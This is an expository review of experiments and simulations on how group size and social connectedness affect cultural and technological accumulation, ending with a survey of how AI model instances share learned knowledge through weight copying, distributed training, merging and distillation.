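In 2013, Maxime Derex and his co-workers used a harder task and larger groups. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, watched a video on toolmaking and then played 15 rounds of a computer game. The same people stayed throughout, so a round was more like a season than a generation. In each round, a player drew either a simple arrowhead, which brought a lower but safer reward, or a complex fishing net, which could earn more. Players could see the others' scores and copy one person's design.

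Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), summarising the result in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, write that only groups of 8 and 16 improved their arrowheads and maintained the quality of their nets. Many of the smaller groups gave up the net. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of the Tasmanian effect, since people who struggled with a difficult technique settled for an easier one. The technique they gave up could certainly have yielded more, whereas this is uncertain for Tasmania.

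Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had actually done worse. A group keeps the net as long as one member still draws it, and a large group has more members who might, so it should keep the net more often even if nobody learns from anyone else. Andersson and Read argued that large groups had kept it less often than this would predict.

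By the last round, neither member was drawing the net in 8 of the 15 pairs. If the members chose independently, that rate implies that each had about a 73 percent chance of drawing the arrowhead. With the same chance, all 16 members of a larger group would draw the arrowhead less than 1 percent of the time, yet one of the 12 groups of 16 had lost the net.

Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected that members of a group influence one another, so their choices don't reveal what a person would do alone. He and his co-authors used all the players' choices to estimate that a lone player would draw the arrowhead 80 percent of the time. The last column below shows how many groups would lose the net if everyone behaved like that lone player. (The reply doesn't list the number of groups, but its probabilities fit 15 pairs and 12 groups of each larger size, which add up to 366 players.)

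| Group size | Groups | Groups that lost the net | Expected without any effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

These figures contradict the claim that larger groups did worse. But they also show that the groups kept the net about as often as they would have if group size had no effect on what each person did. Derex replied that this doesn't matter, because group size is supposed to work mainly by providing more people to draw on. In their 2016 review, Andersson and Read answered that it is hardly surprising if small groups are more likely to lose a skill by accident, and that this is not the effect Henrich described.

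Andersson and Read are right about the mechanism. In Henrich's model, everyone copies the exceptional person, so the average member of a large group should also do better. Players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw the net, but a trend that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large groups are less likely to lose a technique completely, but weak evidence that their members become better at it. The reanalysis did not challenge the separate finding that arrowheads improved.

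### Copying the best person and combining several people's work

Muthukrishna and his co-workers came closer to testing Henrich's mechanism in 2014. They compared chains of one person per generation with chains of five. Participants reproduced a symbol with complicated graphics software in one experiment and tied a difficult knot in the other. Each generation learned from the previous generation's written instructions, finished work or videos. With five demonstrators, the instructions improved, the symbols became more complex, and the chains were more likely to preserve the knots.

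Participants knew how well each demonstrator had scored. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) point out that those who drew the symbol tended to copy the most successful demonstrator, and those who tied the knot overwhelmingly chose to look at only one person's work. These tasks were also harder to work out from the finished product than folding a paper plane is, because an image doesn't show which commands produced it and a tight knot hides the order in which somebody made the loops.

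Kempe and Mesoudi thought that a larger group might also help by letting a learner combine what several demonstrators know instead of choosing the best one, a possibility that Henrich's model leaves out. To test this, they gave 80 students 12 minutes each to start a 100-piece jigsaw from scratch, without a picture of the finished puzzle. The students formed ten chains of four generations, half with one person per generation and half with three. Newcomers could see all the unfinished puzzles from the previous generation.

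If three unfinished puzzles each contain a random 30 of the 100 pieces, together they would show a learner where about 66 different pieces go, compared with 30 for any one puzzle. As expected, the average number of pieces that people connected rose over the generations in the groups of three, while the single-person chains showed no sign of improvement. The number of different pieces across the three puzzles also rose, which suggests that people were combining information from more than one puzzle.

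This contrast is less certain than it looks, because Kempe and Mesoudi tested each trend separately, not whether the two differed. They had only five chains of each kind, with one score per generation in the single-person chains. But an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas had a similar result. When people passed on a written text from memory, more of it survived if each person read two earlier versions instead of one, presumably because one version could fill gaps in the other.

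Combining different people's solutions works well for jigsaws because any correct piece brings the puzzle nearer to completion. Kempe and Mesoudi compare this to a landscape with a single peak, where every step up leads towards the top. Paper planes may be more like a landscape with several peaks. A narrow dart and a broad-winged glider can both fly well, but a plane with the nose of one and the wings of the other may fly worse than either.

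### When more demonstrators made people worse

Fay and colleagues used paper planes again, with 543 students, and corrected the earlier problem with time. Each chain had eight generations of one, two or four people. Learners studied each plane from the previous generation for a minute and a half, with a note of how far it had flown, and then had five minutes to fold their own. Thirty-one of the students instead worked alone, making eight planes in a row and studying their own previous plane each time.

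Groups of four started with an advantage, because their best first-generation plane flew further than those of smaller groups and they had more variety to choose from. Yet by the eighth generation, average flight distance had increased by 1.2 metres in the single-person chains and 0.2 metres in groups of two, and had fallen by 0.2 metres in groups of four. The changes in groups of two and four were too small to distinguish from no change.

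The 2019 experiment challenges the theory more seriously than the 2010 result does. Henrich and his co-authors had attributed the earlier failure to how easy the task was. When a task is very easy, everyone's work is about equally good, so it doesn't matter whom people copy. But the planes in the 2019 experiment differed in quality, and although better ones were available in the larger groups, they didn't spread.

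Fay and colleagues suggest that learners had too much to remember. People can hold about four items in mind at once, and each plane involved at least three: its shape, its flight distance and the way to fold it. Four planes would therefore involve at least 12. Learners also had to remember the best plane after it had gone and, unless it came last, while they studied other planes.

As evidence, Fay and colleagues report that a rater who compared photographs found old and new planes less alike in the larger groups. But average similarity would fall in larger groups even if everyone's memory were perfect. The rater compared 1,449 pairs, exactly the number needed to pair each new plane with every plane its maker had studied. Someone who copied one of four planes perfectly and ignored the rest would therefore have one very similar pair and three dissimilar ones. Comparing each new plane only with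 the old one it most resembled would be a fairer test.

The other explanation is that learners mixed features from different planes. Planes in the larger groups had more folds, as one would expect if people were adding parts of one design to another. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by leaving the old planes on the table while people build. Larger groups should then catch up if the problem is memory, but not if it is mixing.

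### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What learners could study | Could they skip weaker work? | Effect of more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and Millen, planes | People folding, and finished planes | Only by looking away | None found |
| Derex's team, arrowheads and nets | One design of their choice | Yes | Better |
| Muthukrishna's team, images and knots | Any of five demonstrators' work | Yes | Better |
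| Kempe and Mesoudi, jigsaws | Three unfinished puzzles | No need, since pieces add up | Better |
| Fay and colleagues, planes | Every plane in turn | No | No improvement |

Having more people in a group helped when learners could pick out a successful demonstrator and ignore the rest, or add one person's knowledge to another's, but not when they had to divide their attention among designs that were hard to combine. How hard the task is to work out also matters, mainly because someone who can design a good plane alone has little to gain from any demonstrator.

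Fay and colleagues argue that the experiments by Derex and Muthukrishna did not test the basic effect of population size, because learners could filter out unsuccessful work. They are right that those experiments did not separate group size from filtering. But in Henrich's model, a larger population helps only because learners can choose whom to copy, so an experiment that makes choosing harder tests what happens when one of the model's assumptions fails. Its results show that the assumption matters, but they do not refute the theory for cases where people can choose.

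Real learners fall somewhere between these conditions. A young hunter can choose to follow one man and ignore the others, but he has no record of the hunters' scores to consult. The experiments in which large groups did better probably make it too easy to find the best demonstrator, and the 2019 experiment makes it too hard to concentrate on one. Fay and colleagues suggest that people learn best in pairs. They cite experiments in which members talked to one partner at a time, and larger groups developed communication systems that were more effective and easier for newcomers to learn.

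They also mention that people in larger brainstorming groups come up with fewer ideas each. This counts against the claim that invention rises faster than population, but not against the weaker claim that larger groups invent more in total. If each member of a group of eight has half as many ideas as each member of a group of two, the larger group still has twice as many ideas, counting duplicates.

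### Knowing what goes together

All these experiments vary what people can learn from one another. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) also varied whether people could use what they already knew. They recruited 1,243 people online to play an invention game for about ten minutes, either alone or in groups of six. Players started with six items, such as a stone and a branch, and tried combinations of up to three at a time. A successful combination produced a new item, such as a stone axe, which they could use in further combinations. There were 178 new items to find. Very few combinations worked, and a player with only ten items had 285 to try.

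Some players saw pictures of real objects, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules, so they could not use their semantic knowledge of what things are for and what goes with what. Group members could look at what the others had found and how they had made it. They chose the top scorer's work more than 60 percent of the time, although there were five others to choose from, and looked at others' work more often after failures.

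Groups that saw pictures discovered about 70 percent more distinct items than groups that saw symbols, which did no better than computer programs that combined items at random. Social learning and prior knowledge seemed to reinforce each other, because the advantage of having pictures was larger in groups whose members looked at one another's discoveries more often. A likely reason is that someone who understands a discovery can extend it. For example, a player who sees that red paint works on a log might try blue paint, but a player who sees only two unfamiliar symbols can do little more than copy the recipe.

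The evidence that the two abilities reinforce each other is weaker than the evidence for either one alone. Yaman and colleagues did not assign how often people looked at others' work, so the groups that looked more may also have been more motivated. The reinforcing effect appeared only in the number of different items a group found. Working in a group increased the average player's own discoveries by about the same proportion with symbols as with pictures. The experiment does at least agree with a simulation by the same researchers, in which populations with both abilities found about twice as many items as those with social learning alone.

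Yaman and colleagues conclude that people invent efficiently mainly because of knowledge inherited from their culture, not because of general intelligence or reasoning alone. The experiment can't fully separate inherited knowledge from reasoning, because people need to know what an object is before they can reason about it. The recipe writers also chose combinations that make sense, such as a stone and a handle for an axe. The researchers acknowledge that in real invention, common sense can keep people from finding the answer.

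The result adds to Henrich's model, in which improvements come from random variation around the demonstrator's skill. If people's attempts depend on what they already know, the same number of learners can produce many more useful variations in one society than in another. But the experiment compared people working alone with groups of six, so it doesn't show whether a group of 60 would have done better still.

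### From minutes to centuries

Experiments are better than historical records at showing cause and effect. Experimenters set the size of each group, so a group of 16 can't have become large because it made good nets, and they know exactly who could learn from whom. In defending the theory, Henrich and colleagues stress that laboratory groups avoid the uncertainty about contact found in studies of foragers. They also note that larger groups still had an advantage even though people didn't always copy the best person.

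The experimental tasks are a weak test of the theory's main claim, which is about knowledge that no single person could invent, such as how to make the Fuegian arrow. In the 2019 experiment, people who made eight planes alone improved their flight distance by 1.4 metres, slightly more than chains of eight different people. Fay and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly, because those working alone had eight attempts and everyone else had one. Even so, the result shows that one person with 40 minutes to practise could make as much progress as a chain.

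A short task can exaggerate or understate the effect of group size. An apprentice who watches an expert for years can go back and ask questions, which makes copying more accurate and reduces the need for many demonstrators. But real crafts have many more steps to forget, and an apprentice may have to wait months to find out whether a boat or a cloak is any good. Laboratory participants receive a score within minutes on a measure the experimenter chose, while foragers have to discover for themselves which improvements are worth making.

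The transmission chains ran for four to ten generations. This is long enough to reveal a steep decline, such as the loss of one β per generation in Henrich's worked example, but too short to reveal one as slow as the disappearance of bone tools from Tasmania. Most participants were students. Bell's study of weavers in Tonga, who were learning a real craft, is closer to the conditions the theory describes, but Bell did not vary the number of demonstrators.

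The small size of the groups is an even greater limitation. Only Derex's team studied groups of more than six, and Andersson and Read point out that groups of 16 performed worse than groups of 8 in that experiment. The rival models disagree mainly about groups of hundreds or thousands. Online recruitment makes larger groups possible. The 1,243 people who played the invention game could have filled ten groups of 60 and a hundred groups of six.

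## Experiments and field studies on connectedness

The experiments on group size varied how many people a learner could study. Other researchers keep the number of people the same and vary the contact between them. They may count links, meaning how many people each person can learn from, or measure how often linked people meet. They may also look at how much people's knowledge overlaps, since two people who know the same things have little to teach each other.

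Henrich's model has only one scale of skill, and every extra link improves a learner's chance of finding a better demonstrator, so in the model there is no reason to limit contact. But when people can improve a technique in more than one way, contact spreads the best solution so far, and those who adopt it stop working on the alternatives.

### An example with resin and cord

Suppose people can fix a stone point to a spear with resin or cord, and either joint lasts 10 throws. Someone who experiments can improve either method so that the joint lasts 15 throws, and later 20. Cord bound over resin lasts 60 throws, but only if the maker knows the best version of both methods.

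Six people who see all of one another's work will probably never make that joint. As soon as one of them makes a resin joint that lasts for 15 throws, the others switch to resin, because their cord joints still last for only ten. Together they soon reach 20 throws with resin, and nobody has a reason to go back to cord.

If the six live in two separate groups of three, one group may take up resin and the other cord. Each group takes longer to reach 20 throws because fewer people are experimenting. But when someone from one group visits the other, they can try combining the two methods by binding cord over resin.

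This works only if the groups choose different methods. If each group is equally likely to choose either of two methods, two groups will differ half the time, and three groups will include both methods three-quarters of the time.

### One group of six or three pairs

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, used a similarly structured computer game. They divided 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. They started with six ingredients and had 72 turns. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each produced a new ingredient, which opened a separate path, A or B, with two more ingredients to find. To go further, a player had to combine the last ingredients of both paths.

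In 12 of the groups, all six players saw one another's mixtures after every turn. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs. For the first 36 turns, these players saw only their partner's work. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three turns and then returned to their own.

Six of the fully connected groups reached the end of path A and four reached the end of path B, but none reached both. Eleven of the partly connected groups reached the end of A, eight reached the end of B, and seven reached both. All seven then combined the two paths. A difference of seven groups to none would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

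The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they had found their best remedy by turn 35. Players usually took up a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery, which left nobody on the other path. The best starting remedy on either path was worth 48 points, while a good remedy with the next ingredient was worth more than 100. Players earned money for their total score across all turns, so going back to explore the other path would have cost them money.

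Five partly connected groups failed to find both paths. In three of them, about as many as chance would predict, all three pairs took the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but those who were behind switched to the better one after a visit, so contact came too early.

This is strong evidence that full contact can prevent a group from finding a combination, but the result depends on the game's design. The best remedies required both paths, and progress on one path made the other unattractive. The screen also kept a record of how to make each new ingredient, so players couldn't forget. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups in the real world would lose more of what they know.

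An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts had the opposite result. Players searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better even though the map had several peaks. Players could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak could still find a higher one by chance. In the remedy game, players could not make the best mixtures until somebody had made the earlier discoveries. Technology is often like this. For example, nobody could have combined a screw with a lever to make a bench vise before both existed. But people can improve many tools without borrowing from another line of invention, and for these the remedy game gives no reason to limit contact.

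### How much separation is best

Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, added forgetting to the problem. They simulated 600 people, either as one population or in 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Inventions form a tree in which each one opens two possible improvements. In every round, each person has a small chance of inventing something that builds on their most advanced item. People then copy others in their own group, and 1 percent of them visit another group for the next round.

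Learners have a 20 percent chance of miscopying each level of an item, so they seldom copy the most advanced items perfectly. Small groups therefore struggle to keep them.

Another parameter in the simulation, r, sets how much invention depends on variety. A person must know at least C^r different items to improve on an item at level C. If r is 1, improving a level-5 item requires five items, which anyone who has reached level 5 on that branch already knows. It requires eight items if r is 1.3 and 13 if r is 1.6, so the inventor must also have learned from people on other branches.

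| How much invention depends on variety | Best arrangement of 600 people |
|---|---|
| Not at all (r = 1) | One population |
| Weakly (r = 1.3) | Five groups of 120 |
| Strongly (r = 1.6) | Ten groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten were never the best arrangement, because they couldn't maintain complex items. More visiting between groups reduced the benefit of having separate groups. When invention depended strongly on variety, raising the visiting rate from 1 to 10 percent lowered the complexity that ten groups reached, because their knowledge became too similar.

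This model assumes that variety helps invention and doesn't test whether it does. Its result is that the best amount of separation depends on how much variety invention needs, which nobody has measured for real technologies. An archaeologist comparing a divided population with a united one could therefore use the model to explain either outcome, with a high r if the divided population had richer tools and a low r if the united one did.

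Contact between groups is harmful only if one invention discourages work on another. *Greater than the sum of its parts* simulated populations in which inventions don't have this effect. A united population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, compared with about 8,000 when it was split into two isolated halves. Frequent migration between groups still made their tools nearly identical.

Some historical evidence suggests that contact reduces variety in practice. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, players of the board game Go used the widest variety of opening moves after the Second World War when they belonged to many small communities. Variety fell as they sorted themselves into fewer, larger groups. This fits the theory, but the internet and superhuman Go programs also arrived during the study's later periods, and could on their own have changed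 how people played. Less variety also doesn't mean worse play, because players may have dropped bad openings.

Derex and colleagues suggest that political division may have helped Europe towards the Industrial Revolution. If one state ignored an invention, another might pursue it, while ideas still crossed borders. Economists more often argue that rivalry between states encouraged invention. Comparing divided Europe with united China can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that Europe would lead.

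### Contact among forager camps

The Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, live in small camps and often visit one another. In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020) had adults wear wireless sensors for a month. Every hour, the sensors recorded who was within three metres of whom. In seven forest camps with 53 adults, 59 percent of the possible pairs within camps came that close at least once, as did 28 percent of the pairs from different camps. In three coastal camps with 37 adults, the figures were 85 and 56 percent.

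These measurements cover both the number of links and the frequency of contact. They are more direct than the ratings of the islands as high or low contact, though they still don't show who taught whom.

Migliano and colleagues then simulated a version of the remedy game on these networks, with medicinal plants as the ingredients. In each round, two people combined three of their medicines, and people who were often together in real life were more likely to work together. If they discovered a new medicine, their contacts learned of it at once. The simulation ended when a pair combined the two paths. The table gives the average number of rounds this took over 1,000 runs.

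| Who learns of a discovery | Forest group | Coastal group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a fully connected group | 510 | 699 |
| Everyone the discoverers had met | 177 | 517 |
| Only close kin they had met | 61 | 99 |

The coastal group, where most people had met one another, gained much less from its actual network than the forest group did. Sharing news only with close kin helped both groups, because different families could stay on different paths. Dividing people into camps also helped. With kin-only sharing, a single camp of 48 took 129 rounds, about twice as long as the forest group of 53.

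However, the simulation's design greatly favours secrecy. Nobody forgets a medicine or dies before passing it on, so a recipe known to only one family is never lost. The run also stops as soon as two people make the final medicine, even if nobody else learns to make it. The sensor data are field evidence about contact, but the claim that this contact speeds up invention comes entirely from the simulation.

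Field evidence supports the idea that foragers divide up their knowledge. Migliano and colleagues cite research on the BaYaka of central Africa, who pass on medicinal knowledge mainly among kin. The people sampled knew 32 medicinal plants between them, but no individual knew them all.

It is less clear that foragers' networks are especially good for invention. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (Cantor, Chimento and colleagues, 2021) compared six kinds of network in the same game, with everyone given the same number of links in each comparison. Fully connected populations took about 65 percent longer to combine the paths than randomly linked ones. But networks with several layers, like families within camps within regions, came last in seven of the 11 combinations of population size and number of links. No network was best in every combination, and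 the differences were usually small. Fewer links were better in populations of 64 but worse in populations of 324, probably because a large population makes enough separate discoveries to continue along both paths.

Cantor and colleagues also found that the more structured networks could slow the spread of the final product and make it more likely to disappear, so a network that helps people produce an invention can also make it harder for them to keep it.

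Derex and Boyd also doubt that forager bands are separate enough to develop very different technologies. They think that bands of the same people meet too often, and that contact between peoples with different languages matters more. Hill and colleagues found high rates of contact among the Ache and Hadza, which supports this view. Whether bands develop different technologies depends on whether ideas travel between them more slowly than people improve them. Two camps that meet every month could separately develop a plant remedy that takes one afternoon to discover, but not a new kind of boat that takes a generation to perfect.

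### Faster invention and unequal knowledge

Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, ran the remedy game on many more networks, including those of the Agta. Members of a university karate club combined the paths in about half as many steps as the coastal Agta, though the two groups were nearly the same size. A network of collaborators in a university department took 43 steps, compared with 145 for the forest Agta. Both university networks did better with fewer links, which weakens the case that forager society is specially suited to invention.

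Simulated populations also did better in many small, loosely linked cliques than in a few large ones, and when people shared each discovery with only some of their contacts. Letting people swap contacts at random did not help and sometimes slowed progress. This seems to conflict with the Montpellier experiment, where visits between pairs were essential. The results probably differ because the pairs had no other contact, while the simulated networks already had enough links for ideas to spread.

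Larger populations finished sooner, but they needed about the same total number of attempts. For example, a population of 100 that finishes in 100 steps makes 10,000 attempts, as does a population of ten that finishes in 1,000 steps. The speed of invention in this game therefore rises only in proportion to population size. This supports the weak claim that larger populations invent more, but not the strong claim that invention rises faster than population.

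Moser and Smaldino measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone's best item is equally valuable and approaches one if a single person has everything of value. The changes that sped up invention also increased inequality. The coefficient was 0.265 in the university department and 0.153 among the forest Agta. Some inequality is unavoidable, because a group can't preserve different solutions without some members having worse ones. In connected networks, the gap eventually closes as discoveries spread, though it can last for some time after the final discovery.

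All the simulated people had the same ability, but a few looked like geniuses because they made the decisive combinations. They tended to hold central positions, where discoveries from both paths could reach them. An outstanding record of invention therefore doesn't prove outstanding talent. Because ability didn't vary, the simulation can't test whether talent matters. The coefficient also doesn't measure wealth or power, which depend on who profits from an invention.

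### Who already knows what

These networks describe who can share with whom, but two networks of the same shape can contain very different knowledge. If ten people each know ten skills, the group's total can range from ten skills, if everyone knows the same ones, to 100, if no one's knowledge overlaps. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* uses this reasoning to explain how specialists can enlarge a population's repertoire. But in a group with 100 skills, only one person knows each skill, so the group loses ten skills when someone dies.

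Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, tested how much it matters what people share. Ten simulated players combined items such as water and fire in a game with 720 items. A language model wrote and revised sharing rules that could depend on what each player already knew. A rule might, for example, send a recipe only to players who lacked its ingredients. The best rules led to 33 percent more discoveries, on average, than the best of several standard arrangements, including random networks and visits between pairs.

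Colas and colleagues then replayed each rule with the same players sharing at the same times, but chose at random what they shared, and the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that the number of links and the frequency of contact are incomplete measures of connectedness. But a discovery counted towards the total even if only one player had made it, so groups scored higher for variety, and the score did not measure how well they would preserve their knowledge.

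### Surnames and patents in the United States

The best field evidence on variety and invention comes from Posch, Schulz and Henrich (2026), in *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation*. They compared the surname diversity of American counties between 1850 and 1940 with the patents that inventors there obtained. Surname diversity is high in a county with many different family names and low in one where a few names are very common.

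A simple correlation would prove little, because a booming county attracts both immigrants and inventors. The researchers therefore used changes in the mix of surnames caused by past immigration. National immigration rose and fell for reasons largely unrelated to any one county, and some counties attracted more of each wave than others, so the resulting changes were close to random. They found that greater diversity increased both the number and quality of inventions.

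Individual inventors also became more productive as diversity rose, so the result isn't only due to inventive people moving to diverse places. That makes it stronger evidence than the comparison of patents in large and small cities. The main remaining risk is that whatever attracted immigrants to a county, such as new factories, also helped its inventors independently of diversity.

It is less clear which kind of connectedness surnames measure. An earlier version, *Surname Diversity, Social Ties and Innovation* (2023), treated low surname diversity as a sign that people dealt mainly with others who thought like them. By 2026 the researchers described surname diversity as a measure of cultural diversity. They now suggest that it helped both by providing more ideas and skills to combine and by encouraging the varied contacts through which people share ideas. Surname diversity may therefore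 reflect both how much people's knowledge overlaps and who meets whom.

This may be why more mixing helped the counties but hurt the students in Montpellier. The students all started with the same six ingredients and had to create any variety themselves, and constant contact prevented them from doing so. Immigrants brought skills that had developed separately, often over centuries, so contact with them gave a county more skills to combine. The benefit could shrink as newcomers and their neighbours learned from one another, unless new arrivals kept bringing different knowledge.

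## How AI instances pass on what they have learned

The immigrants in American counties brought their skills with them, but an AI system doesn't automatically keep what it learns on the job. How connected a group of AI systems is therefore depends on the technical means of passing knowledge between them.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output. Afterwards, a developer can run many instances of the model at once. The instances share weights, but each works from its own context, which is text that includes its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its attempts.

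An instance can learn from its context, for example by trying another repair when an error message shows that the first has failed. But its weights normally stay the same while it works, and its experience is lost when the context ends unless it is passed on. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes current models as largely static once deployed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves a difficult customer request today but starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. Developers can pass experience on by changing the weights that later instances use or by adding to other instances' contexts.

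### Copying weights

Copying a model's weights gives a new instance everything the model learned in training. The copy is exact, so there is no copying loss, in the sense of Henrich's equation, for anything already in the weights. The copy also needs little storage, since 27 billion weights at four bits each take up about 13.5 gigabytes.

New instances copied from the original weights all start with the same knowledge, which includes nothing that earlier instances have learned since training ended. Instances can still behave differently, because their contexts differ and because models usually generate text partly at random.

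### Pooling what many copies learn in training

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital minds have a great advantage over people because thousands of identical copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to teach by getting learners to imitate them, which Hinton calls slow and painful. His abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

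Training works much as he describes. For each batch of data, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. Together, these results form the gradient. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model process different batches, average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights.

Averaging after every step takes a great deal of communication. A method called DiLoCo reduces this by letting each copy, or learner, train alone for a number of steps, H, before it exchanges anything. The averaged change is then

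Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where M is the number of learners, θ_old is the value of a weight at the last exchange and θ_m is the value that learner m has reached. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and three learners move it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.47. Then Δ is −0.02, and subtracting it gives a new shared value of 0.52. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries the weights some way further in the direction of earlier changes.

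*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that researchers have used such methods on models of up to 10 billion weights, with up to 500 times less communication. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that when learners exchange their changes less often, the changes combine less well. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets learners continue without waiting for slow or broken machines. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing the work among 16 learners raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 percent.

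All this happens during training, but Hinton's best-known illustration suggests that copies share what they learn immediately. He compares digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, objects that today's language models don't learn in real time. They seem to because the system stores earlier conversation and puts it back into the context. This objection is sound. The article also raises the possibility that one copy's data could call for a higher weight and another's for a lower one. This is a weaker point because such conflicts are routine in training, and averaging usually deals with them.

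Hinton's figures for speed may also overstate how much knowledge copies share. In an interview clip that CEOInterviews published as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, but not all of those bits necessarily carry new knowledge. If one copy has learned a single debugging trick, its update may contain a trillion numbers and still convey little more than a paragraph would. His comparison is most convincing when each copy has learned a lot from its own data and much of what it learned is hard to put into words.

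### Merging models that trained separately

Developers can also merge models that have already been trained separately. The most common method combines several specialists trained from the same base model, such as one for mathematics and one for code. Developers subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's weights to get a task vector, which records what the extra training changed. They then average the task vectors, scale the result and add it to the base model's weights. Merging takes little compute because it requires no further training.

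Averaging the weights of specialist models can cause interference, where their changes cancel out. If learning mathematics raised a weight by 0.04 and learning code lowered it by 0.04, the average change is zero and the merged model keeps neither. Averaging removes exactly the variance between the specialists at each weight, and *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to estimate the damage before a merge. It reports seven destructive merges at the default setting, six of them between publicly released specialists.

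However, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging assorted public models often produced one with better general abilities than the best of its sources. Methods that made large changes to the weights caused severe forgetting. The more conservative methods kept the merged model very close to the base model, which also limits how much it can gain from the specialized models.

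The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that merged models keep their skills most reliably when the original models are similar in size, their tasks are related and the merging method accounts for interference. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes adjusting specialist models before merging so that they disrupt one another less, which improved on the best existing method by up to 2.9 percent. Merging therefore suits models that have much in common, whereas people gain most from contact with others who know different things.

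### Adding knowledge after training

A developer has to train the model again to get an instance's discovery into the weights. New training tends to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught Qwen3, an openly available model, 20 invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is colder than −10 °C. When the training for each fact repeated a single statement, the final model correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46 percent. The original model scored 91 percent when it had the relevant fact in its context, though the marking was more lenient.

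Whether the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. After training on ten more facts, the model correctly answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about an earlier fact if the later training was varied, and 8 to 9 percent if it was repetitive. How the researchers had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

The model also forgot less than its answers suggested. In 54 cases with repetitive training, it failed every question about a fact but had typically kept 69 percent of the original gain in the likelihood it gave to a sentence stating that fact, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the invented facts contradicted common knowledge, so a model might more easily retain a discovery that fits what it already knows.

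Self-distillation is a more direct way to move information from a context into the weights. The developer gives the model a fact in its context and trains a version without the fact to respond in the same way. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to learn with less forgetting. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes claims that it makes continual learning almost seamless. O'Neill and colleagues' results don't support a claim that strong. Their three versions of the method preserved 13 to 31 percent, less than direct training on varied examples.

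Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens what worked, seems to cause less forgetting of earlier skills than training on supplied examples. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found this in two families of models and attributed it to the models training on their own attempts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same advantage in another test, but the models took longer to learn the new task that way.

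Some researchers are trying to let models keep learning after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method for compressed models, which store rounded weights. The method makes changes too small to alter the rounded values and keeps them in a separate file, which developers can later remove. Models trained this way correctly answered 78 to 88 percent of a set of obscure questions that the released versions had got wrong. The method is promising for adding facts but is still experimental.

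### Training one model on another's output

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student may train on text the teacher has written, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The probabilities contain more information than the text, because they also show which other words were likely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) calls distillation one of the most widely used techniques in language model development. Developers use it to pass abilities to newer models and to make smaller, cheaper ones.

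Unlike copying and averaging, distillation works even when the student and teacher have different designs. But the student learns by imitation, which Hinton considers a slow way for people to learn. It learns only what the teacher's output on the training prompts shows.

Rare knowledge is easily lost when one model learns from another. If a teacher uses a technique in one answer out of 1,000, a random set of 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of not including it. A student that learned only from those answers would never use the technique, and neither would any model that learned only from that student. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse. It resembles the chance loss of traits in small human populations, and developers can counter it in the same way, by drawing on a larger and more varied pool of examples.

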